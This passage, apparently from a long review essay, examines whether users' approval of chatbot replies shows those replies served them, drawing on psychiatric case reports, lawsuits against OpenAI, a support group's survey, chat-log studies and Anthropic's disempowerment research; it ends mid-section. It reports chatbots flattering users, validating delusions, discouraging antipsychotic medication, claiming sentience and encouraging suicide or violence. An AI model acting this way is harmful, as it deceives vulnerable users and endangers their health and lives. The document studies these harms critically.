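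The man showed his approval by acting on the chatbot's advice. Doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania. The chatbot discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements, and he declined the drug, telling staff that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. Refusing treatment is stronger evidence of endorsement than thanks would have been, because he risked his health by following the advice. But many of the messages described by Shah and Morrin are questions, and he seems to have wanted true answers. Shah and Morrin found no request for supportive replies in the transcript, though he may have made one in a separate chat. He is therefore more like the man who welcomes a reply because he believes it than like the widower who would rather have comfort than the truth.

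The hospital detained him under the Mental Health Act after doctors found that he lacked capacity to consent to admission. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. Back at home, he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He recognised that the chatbot had amplified his ideas and contributed to conflict with his family, and he agreed to stay off it.

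In a statement for the case report, he later wrote, "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever", when in fact he was losing control. He trusted AI because he had used it at home and at work for years and found it reliable. As the conversation went on, he became attached to the chatbot and ignored his family, friends and doctors. Once he was well, he put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. One prompt is not a fair comparison with a week of conversation, but it showed him that he could have had a different answer. He still sees "both the risks and the potential" in the experience, and he has gone on studying consciousness. He regrets his dependence on the chatbot but not the curiosity that came with it, so anyone who defers to his later judgement would have to consider the two separately.

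Later events complicate the plainest apparent harm in the case, his refusal of olanzapine. During a further six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital, he stopped taking it again, against medical advice, and doctors judged that he now had capacity to refuse it. By then he had agreed to stay off ChatGPT, so the chatbot's advice was probably not his main reason. He recovered anyway, although the earlier doses may have helped. Perhaps he disliked olanzapine from the start, and the chatbot supplied an argument for a choice he was already inclined to make. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

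### Shorter reports from clinics

A 26-year-old medical professional in California understood how language models work and still came to believe she could reach her dead brother through one. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reviewed her chat logs. She took a prescription stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had just gone 36 hours without proper sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked ChatGPT whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him and that nobody could download his full consciousness. She pressed it to "unlock" more and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces of him online and described tools for "digital resurrection". It also told her, "You're not crazy," and hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

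She showed her endorsement by steering the chatbot, asking until it gave her what she was looking for. Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusion within a week, but she still approved of the conversations. She went back to the chatbot, named it Alfred and had long conversations about whether it liked her. Three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she travelled by air, slept little and relapsed. She was now using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues judge that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that she might have become ill the first time without it too. When she left hospital again, she said she had always been prone to magical thinking and planned to use ChatGPT only for professional purposes.

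*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the patient most like the man with the tablets, a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. His doctors prescribed an antipsychotic for a first episode of psychosis, but it had done little after six weeks. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". When he told Noah he was worried about the drug, the chatbot affirmed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. With his agreement, the doctors switched him to a long-acting injection.

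Over about three months the delusion weakened, and he began to say he was disappointed in the chatbot for "misleading" him. An informed-preference theorist would predict this change of mind, but it came after four weekly sessions in which staff taught him that chatbots are sycophantic and can reinforce unsafe beliefs. A critic could say that his doctors produced his disappointment, just as earlier influences had produced his trust in Noah. The difference is that staff told him what they were trying to do and why, and what they told him about chatbots was true. They also avoided arguing over whether Noah was right and talked about the risk to his health, which he could weigh without first giving up the delusion.

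Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, sent over three months. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said that she used to talk to it for five hours a night and that "it was like a replacement friend". This explains why she valued the conversations, but it does not clearly condemn them. Her manic symptoms cleared after three weeks of treatment, and doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a virus, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Because she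 was a child, even Mill would have let her parents intervene, so her approval carries less weight here, whatever caused it.

### Allegations against OpenAI

The lawsuits contain more dramatic material than the clinical reports, but their evidence is weaker because plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote, and no public report shows that a court has tested their claims. The suits concern GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since retired.

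Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, says that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for recipes, weightlifting and career advice. On 1 March 2025 he told it that he believed he was the "son of man", a biblical title for Christ, but could not really bring himself to believe it. ChatGPT replied that Jesus too had wrestled with his role in the wilderness, and that Lines might be "being prepared for something". Later in the conversation he wrote that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT answered that he might have a divine calling, that Moses and John the Baptist had also doubted, and that doubt was "part of the journey".

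Lines was asking for a check on his belief, and the chatbot turned his doubt into evidence for it. The London patient got the same kind of reply to a question about mania. Once doubts are treated as support, nothing the user says against the belief can weaken it, so his continued use of the chatbot is little evidence of what he would have preferred on reflection. Lines nevertheless grew fond of the chatbot. He called it his "bestie" and said it felt like a sister, and it replied with similar affection. His lawyers say that it later posed as God, and that when he wrote on 28 March that he wanted to "come home" to God, it answered, "Then come." He attempted suicide that day and survived.

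He went back to the chatbot within days. Ars Technica (2026) reports that he told it his "attempt to go offline" had failed, and it asked whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time". His lawyers say the chatbot was trying to draw him back towards suicide. It was copying his own computer slang, so its meaning is less certain than they suggest, but it was a dangerous thing to write to a man in his condition. He needed six months before he could read the logs. He sued on 1 July 2026. OpenAI told Reuters that it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support (Reuters, published in The Straits Times as *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*).

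The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother from Alabama, filed a similar suit over her suicide in June 2025. Dupré's (2026) *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* reports that she too had begun by using the chatbot for ordinary tasks, such as emails and expenses. Her family alleges that it came to treat her as a prophet and told her that she was not delusional. If so, she or someone close to her had probably raised the possibility. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*, the lawyers also allege that the chatbot told her she must die to fulfil her destiny, that its system would preserve her soul, and that she would return in a purified form. Slovenske novice's *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice*, relaying the Daily Mail, adds that on the day she died she asked the chatbot whether she was ready and could go ahead, and that it gave her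 permission.

If the allegations are accurate, Madison trusted the chatbot almost completely, because she made her decision to act depend on its answer. But a person who asks for permission has not quite made up her mind. She also seems to have expected to come back, much as the man crossing the unsafe bridge in Mill's example expects to reach the other side. Many religious people expect a life after death, and others do not usually override their choices for that reason. A promise that a company's software will keep someone's soul is different because it is a false claim about a product. Madison is dead, so no one can ask her whether she would stand by her approval. OpenAI expressed condolences, said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychological care, and disputes the allegations.

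John Jacquez welcomed ChatGPT's validation at the time but has since changed his mind about it. He has schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with mood symptoms, and he told Futurism that he had been stable from 2019 to 2024. He then asked ChatGPT about a "mathematical cosmology" he thought he had discovered. His relatives doubted it, but the chatbot told him it was important. "I felt great at the time", he said. He was admitted to hospital in September 2024 and again the following spring, after the chatbot had claimed to be a conscious being called Amari and told him he was a prophet. He kept using it after treatment. In May 2025 he told it that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and short of sleep, and it replied that the vision was a revelation, not a hallucination.

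Jacquez now says that OpenAI "manipulated me" by using his data to draw him in further. He is alleging hidden influence, which Susser and his co-authors' definition of manipulation requires, and he would have to show that the company aimed to influence him in this way. His account of his earlier episodes bears more directly on endorsement. He says he recognised then that his thoughts were delusional and sought help, but did not do so this time. His doubts began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, and grew as he read press reports about other users. If he remembers this correctly, his approval depended partly on the chatbot continuing to agree with him. But he gave this account in the week he filed suit, and saying that he was well until GPT-4o arrived also helps his claim. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Futurism's request for comment.

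Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in August 2025. He had posted hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that in these videos the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him, and said he had a divine purpose. It also affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him and that a printer in the house was a surveillance device. The videos are unusually strong evidence that he approved of what ChatGPT told him, because people do not usually publish hours of conversations they are ashamed of. In a statement included in Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges*, Soelberg's son says ChatGPT fed his father's delusions and isolated him from the real world.

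Soelberg's endorsement of the replies could at most settle whether they were good for him. His mother had endorsed nothing, and Mill's defence of liberty never covered harm to other people. The two deaths have led to separate suits, one for her estate and one for his. 860 AM The Answer's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* quotes the suit for his estate, which describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". That wording suggests that much of his suspicion predated the chats, although the estate's lawyers argue that the chatbot then built on it. OpenAI said it has widened access to crisis hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added parental controls.

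Zane Shamblin's case differs from the others because the published accounts describe a plan for suicide but no delusion. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Shamblin, who was 23, told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life, and it answered with a farewell that told him "you did good". His parents sued in November 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his death, so they do not accept that the plan was simply his own. In the other cases, an observer can identify a false belief and argue that the user would have wanted something else had he known the truth. Shamblin may have been wrong about his prospects, but nobody reports a factual mistake that a warning could have corrected. Someone who thinks the reply harmed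 him has to argue that despair or the conversation itself distorted his preference, or that death was bad for him whatever he preferred.

Adam Raine's parents claim that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son information about suicide and helped him write a note. They argue, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This test depends on what customers in general expect, so a jury could find the product defective even if the user strongly approved of its replies.

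By Dupré's count, OpenAI faced more than two dozen such suits by July 2026. At the end of January, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy had ordered that one court manage 13 of them together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Other sources, including National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), give the number as 12. The group includes the Raine and Soelberg cases, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Shamblin's. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the court found common questions of law and fact, which is a reason to handle the cases together but not a judgment on who is right. By early October 2026, no verdict, settlement or ruling on causation had been publicly reported in any of these cases.

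### 185 accounts from users and the people around them

A larger collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that AI chatbots have harmed them or someone they know. The group gathered reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded what each account described, and a third rater settled disagreements.

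The raters coded delusions as clearly present in 102 accounts. Fifty of those accounts also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Only three of the 185 accounts described a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs. The most common theme among the delusions was that the AI was conscious. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

Users and the people around them described different things:

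| Feature in the account | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The gap for loss of insight is 37.9 percentage points, partly because users who currently lack insight cannot report that they lack it. The 21 users who described losing it had probably recovered enough to look back. Recruitment widens the gap because the form invited reports of harm. Someone who still believes that a chatbot has revealed his mission has no reason to fill it in, but a relative may. Symptoms were ongoing in 24 of the accounts from relatives and others, compared with 6 of the users' own. Morrin and colleagues add that the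 people around a user may report mainly the more severe or conspicuous cases.

The gap therefore can't show how often users misjudge their own conversations. It does suggest that many users who are still persuaded won't complain, so developers should not take a lack of complaints as a sign that those users are well.

Relatives can be wrong too. Some may describe a sincere but unusual belief about AI as a loss of insight, and a former partner's account may reflect the breakup as much as the chatbot. The form also included direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships or called the AI conscious, but none about how the chatbot had replied. This may explain why relatives reported so much isolation and so little encouragement of harm.

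Relatives seldom see the conversations. Of the 21 accounts of a chatbot encouraging harm, 20 came from users. Users were also more likely to report that they had lost control of their use, which a relative may mistake for enthusiasm. Relatives tend to notice changes in the person instead. The parents of Aquilina's patient noticed that their daughter had stopped sleeping, but discovered what the chatbot had told her only when they took her phone. A user who lives alone and never regains insight would probably be missing from both users' and relatives' accounts, and companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot in the whole collection.

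### What the cases leave open

These accounts reached doctors, lawyers or a support group because somebody thought something had gone wrong. Users who welcomed similar replies and came to no harm had no reason to contact them. The reports therefore show that endorsement and serious harm can occur together, but not how often they do. The collections may also overlap. Some plaintiffs may be among the 185, since Jacquez sought help from the Human Line Project. Morrin is also an author of both the survey and the London case report. He and one co-author receive research funding from OpenAI for other work, and another co-author runs the Human Line Project.

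Diagnoses are most reliable in the clinical reports, where doctors examined the patient. Morrin and colleagues had only short written accounts and could not check any diagnosis. Their raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of cases before the third rater stepped in, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. Some accounts left out how firmly the person held the belief or whether evidence had shifted it, and without those details a reader cannot tell a delusion from an odd idea.

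Later regret is also hard to interpret, because by the time these users condemned the chatbot, they had gone through treatment, lessons on how chatbots work, press coverage or a lawsuit, and any of these can change how a person remembers feeling. Chat logs help because they record what the user wrote at the time. The London transcript and the Californian woman's logs are the best of these, since doctors read them at length. Excerpts in a complaint are weaker evidence because complaints are partisan. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the same caution about the motion to join the California cases.

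No case here proves that a chatbot caused an illness or a death. The clinical patients had other risk factors, including drugs, stimulants, lost sleep and a family history of mood disorder. Some cases are also likely to be coincidences. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate, which has not been peer reviewed, that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At this scale, many people will be talking to a chatbot when they fall ill for other reasons.

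But a reply can be against someone's interest without causing his illness, for instance if he would otherwise have taken his medicine or seen a doctor sooner. The strongest candidate for this is the 19-year-old whom the chatbot encouraged to skip doses, because he did so and grew more stable once injections replaced his daily tablets. But Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the chatbot only a likely contributor, since a young man who did not think he was ill might have stopped his tablets without encouragement.

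## Chat logs and user ratings from deployed chatbots

The reported cases include only some of the messages between each user and the chatbot. Full logs show how often the chatbot agreed, how the user responded, and whether they came back the next day. Ratings record the user's own judgment of a conversation as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also collected the 185 accounts from users and relatives. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so the delusional thinking in all 19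 logs is a result of how the logs were selected and is not evidence about chatbot users in general.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o. One user's log makes up 31% of the messages, and the two largest logs make up almost half, so percentages of all messages may mainly reflect those two users.

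A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes. Each code describes something a single message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The team could not read every message, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes. The model scored how well each code fit a message on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about self-harm and violence required at least 9.

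To check the model's work, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each one. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.566. On a similar measure, the human raters' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.613. The model's mistakes were mostly false alarms. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, the model found a match in 49 of 280 messages, while the human majority found a match in only 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, though the error varies from code to code. The counts of suicidal and violent messages are more reliable, because two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They kept 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent.

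On average across the 19 users, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one of six behaviours that Moore and colleagues class as sycophancy. (Their introduction gives a figure of more than 80%.) In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas. One told a user that he had just described the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. But the six behaviours also include summarising what the user has said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages. Therapists do this too, and a summary doesn't validate a belief unless it also affirms it. The total therefore overstates how often the chatbots validated their users, although Moore and colleagues noticed that summaries often led straight into praise.

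The chatbots' replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. The table gives the estimated chance of each response within the three messages after a user's disclosure:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

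The study's text also gives a lower figure, 17%, for encouraging violence. Both figures are uncertain because they are based on so few messages. One user wrote that he would kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. He appears to be the user who, according to the study's log summaries, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

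Acknowledging despair is often good practice, and Moore and colleagues cite research in which talking about suicidal thoughts helped patients. But a suicidal person could be equally grateful to a chatbot that acknowledged his pain and to one that agreed he should end his life, so his thanks would not show which reply he had received.

Users in the logs also seem to have wanted different things from their chatbots. One user, discussing whether AI was sentient, cited articles and the opinions of people he knew, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. He seems to have wanted the truth and, like the man with the tablets, to have welcomed the answers because he believed them. Another user asked the chatbot to disregard reality and talked to it in obscure metaphors. False replies were not obviously a problem for that user. A theory of informed preference can easily explain what went wrong for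 the user who cited articles, but it gives weaker grounds for objecting to replies that someone wanted whether or not they were true.

### Does staying in a conversation count as approval?

Several of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot, which is strong endorsement if continued use counts as endorsement. They were free to stop, and people usually abandon products that bore or annoy them.

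Moore and colleagues measured how many more messages followed different kinds of messages, comparing messages at similar relative positions in their conversations. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, exaggerated its abilities or told the user that his ideas had grand significance also preceded longer conversations.

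This shows that declarations of love are more common in long conversations, but not that they kept people talking. Among messages at the same relative position, those with more messages after them come from longer conversations. For example, a message halfway through a conversation of 200 messages has 100 after it, while one halfway through a conversation of 1,000 has 500. Moore and colleagues allow both that the declarations may have made conversations longer and that people who talk for hours may be more likely to make them.

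They also found that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest itself and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. A user whose affection is returned may stay because he enjoys it, or because he thinks a conscious being needs him. Many users worried that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and some devised rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory between sessions. If a user keeps talking out of duty to a being he wrongly believes is suffering, his staying does not show that the conversation is good for him.

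Users may also stay because they feel compelled to, as some in the Human Line Project's collection described. Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to do something from being attracted to it, and the number of messages measures only the disposition. Moore and colleagues also cite research showing that some companion apps use emotional manipulation when users try to end a conversation. The harder a product makes it to leave, the weaker a user's staying is as evidence of what he wants.

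Continued use is better evidence when the user has considered the case against the chatbot. One of the 19 users told his chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied to him. He then excused it, saying it had not known it was lying, and added that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". He had learned something that should have lowered his trust, and he stayed anyway. But he still believed the chatbot was a friend he could wrong by leaving, and his loyalty depended on that belief.

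In a separate study, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed many of the same users. Moore, who worked on both studies, reports with his colleagues that these interviews support what the logs show. That makes the record of events more credible, but it does not show whether the users would now endorse the conversations.

### What counts as disempowerment

A sample of people who reported harm cannot show how common such conversations are or how ordinary users rate them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions using conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data outsiders cannot see.

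They call a person situationally disempowered if any of three things is true of him, and the more it is true, the more disempowered he is:

1. he has a false picture of the world;
2. he makes value judgements that do not reflect what he really values;
3. he acts in ways that conflict with his values.

A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. They think people have to discover their own values, and that an AI may disempower users by replacing their judgement with its own, even if this is meant to help them.

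This definition is only partly preference-based. It assesses each person's judgements and actions by his own values, but it applies the same standard of accuracy to everyone's beliefs. The widower who would rather be comforted than know whether his wife forgave him still counts as disempowered if the chatbot gives him a false belief. Sharma and colleagues say they chose these three conditions because failing any of them can lead a person to do things he might later regret. That reason depends on the person's own later judgement, so it is weaker for someone who would never regret being deceived.

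Deferring to a chatbot is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls patients' access to drugs and shapes how they understand their own health. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but the potential is not realised if the doctor acts in what patients consider their best interest. A single transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured potential disempowerment. They counted disempowerment as "actualised" only when the transcript contained a sign of it, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

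### How often it happens

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small language model first removed conversations where distortion was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since rating a severe case as moderate would count as agreement.

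Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, severe potential for distorting value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and for distorting actions in about 1 in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

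A conversation counts as severe if the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or makes up information, so not all severe conversations are with deluded people. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears he has a rare disease because of common symptoms. If Claude confirmed without caveats that he had the disease, the conversation would be rated severe, but the user might only be anxious and change his mind after a blood test.

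Outright invention was rare, though. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which a user stated a belief, the chatbot emphatically affirmed it, and the user built on the answer. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and others believed they were prophets or divine beings. In most of the groups of conversations the researchers examined, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users sometimes asked "am I crazy?", but they seldom tested the chatbot's answers.

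Claude Opus 4.5 had to judge which beliefs were false from the transcript alone. It could not check whether a user who reported being followed was right, or whether a user had a religious calling. Someone who thinks observers are too quick to override users' endorsement could fairly object that the study sometimes treats an unusual belief as a mistake. The objection is weaker for conversations in which the chatbot took a technical glitch or a coincidence as proof of a conspiracy, because that evidence did not support the conclusion even if the conspiracy was real.

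### Who gave a thumbs-up

For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each category with the share in the whole sample:

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above baseline for all three |
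| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not his own | Substantially below baseline |
| Signs that the user had acted against his values | Substantially below baseline |

The December conversations help to explain the difference. In about 50 of them, users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods and appeared to act on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages, cancelling subscriptions or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or damaged their health. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In about 50 others, users had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, often to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Many of these users regretted it immediately, including one who wrote, "It wasn't me".

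Someone who sends a love letter he didn't write finds out quickly if it has failed, because the other person blocks him or stops replying. He can also still tell that the letter didn't sound like the way he talks to people he loves. But a man whom a chatbot has convinced that his family is spying on him will see their anger as more evidence of the plot, so he keeps approving of the chatbot's responses despite the damage. A thumbs-up is therefore a particularly poor guide to a person's interest when the chatbot has misled him about the facts he would need to judge it.

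The way the researchers identified these conversations exaggerates the contrast. As they point out, they often recognised that users had acted against their values because the users expressed regret, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising. The false-belief group probably has a similar problem. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and thanks to Claude for saving the day, and people who write such things are likely to press thumbs-up. Users who adopted a false belief without saying so, or who realised their mistake a week later, would have been much harder to find.

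Only some users rate conversations, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to respond when a conversation seems especially good or bad. Ratings can also miss widespread regret. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tells 100 users that their employer is spying on them. Forty later discover that this is false and never open the chatbot again. The other sixty still believe it, and twelve of them press thumbs-up. Every rating is positive, although 40% of the users would now condemn the reply.

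The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user who liked Claude's help with a letter but disliked its opinion of his brother could give only one rating for both. Users also did not see an alternative response, and someone who prefers agreement to no answer may still prefer a kind, honest answer to agreement. Sharma and colleagues make the more limited argument that if users noticed the potential for disempowerment and disliked it, their ratings should have reflected that. They considered adjusting for the subject of the conversation but found the same pattern in every subject area. This makes it less likely that the pattern exists only because people who talk about their relationships give higher ratings than people whose code did not work.

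Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some people may prefer to let someone else decide, and adults are free to hand a decision to a friend or a priest. The ratings do not distinguish people who do this knowingly from people who have not noticed how much they are handing over.

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. As models improve, users may complain less about simple failures, so personal conversations would make up more of the ratings even if they had not become more common.

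### Does training pass on what users reward?

Developers often use human judgements to train a preference model, which scores possible replies, and then train a chatbot to give replies that score well. If people approve of disempowering replies, a preference model might learn to give them high scores.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts, chosen from 3,600 as especially likely to draw disempowering replies. In some, the user asked the chatbot to confirm a claim, and in others the user asked what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then took a set of these replies, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger and larger sets. The larger the set, the more strongly the preference model's scores affect which kind of reply is kept.

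The share of winning replies that were disempowering did not change substantially as the sets grew. It would have risen if the preference model had favoured such replies and fallen if it had penalised them. The model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not favour disempowerment as strongly as raw ratings might suggest. But it offered little protection against it, and sometimes gave the top score to a disempowering reply when a better one was available.

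The result is weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers picked prompts to cause trouble. The judge was also unreliable. It sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, or treated the same advice as acceptable because it ended with a phrase like "but you know best". These errors could hide a real preference in either direction.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

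In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it so flattering that many users complained publicly. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had released the update partly because trials with users had gone well, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

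Users had therefore helped to create the update by approving of individual replies, and they rejected it once they saw its overall behaviour. This fits Parfit's distinction between total and global preferences well. A thumbs-up records satisfaction with one conversation, and adding up millions of them gives something like the total view. The complaints were closer to a global judgement, since people were saying what kind of chatbot they wanted. OpenAI could have cited users' preferences to justify either the update or its withdrawal, depending on which preferences it counted.

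Many users also loved GPT-4o as a whole. They protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. They campaigned again before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some said that GPT-4o had helped them through grief, illness or loneliness. Others found it better to write with. Many insisted that they knew it was software and resented people who treated their attachment as a symptom. They argued that adults should be free to choose a source of comfort that carries some risk, and that OpenAI should respond to harm to some users by improving safeguards, not by taking the model away from everyone. They also thought it wrong for a company to invite people to rely on a product and then remove it with little warning.

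The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is much stronger evidence of considered preference than a thumbs-up. The campaigners had used the model for months, could compare it with its successor, and had heard the case against it. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, John Jacquez began to doubt what the old model had told him, but the campaigners went through the same change and still wanted it back. For at least some of them, a defender of informed preference would have trouble naming a fact they had missed.

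The campaign is weaker evidence that particular replies were good for people. Those who kept campaigning felt they had benefited, and users who had been harmed had little reason to join them. A widow could want GPT-4o back because it helped her grieve and still think it should never have validated delusions or told another user to distrust his doctors.

A critic might answer that the model produced the attachment its users defended, and that Parfit's addict would also protest if someone took away his supply. But the addict always regrets his addiction, whereas these campaigners looked back on their time with GPT-4o and were glad of it, so Parfit's global view would count their preference in the model's favour. To discount that preference, the critic would need something more, such as evidence that a user had drifted away from his friends without noticing and then decided he had never needed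 them. That may be true of some campaigners, but it is no reason to discount the preference of someone who kept her friends and her job and liked talking to GPT-4o in the evenings.

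## Experiments on whether people prefer agreement and what correction changes

A thumbs-up rates only the reply a user saw, so we can't tell from it what they would have thought of a different one. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning who receives agreement, so that the people who seek it out don't all end up in one group. They can also tell participants afterwards that a chatbot misled them and see what changes.

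### Higher ratings for the chatbot that takes your side

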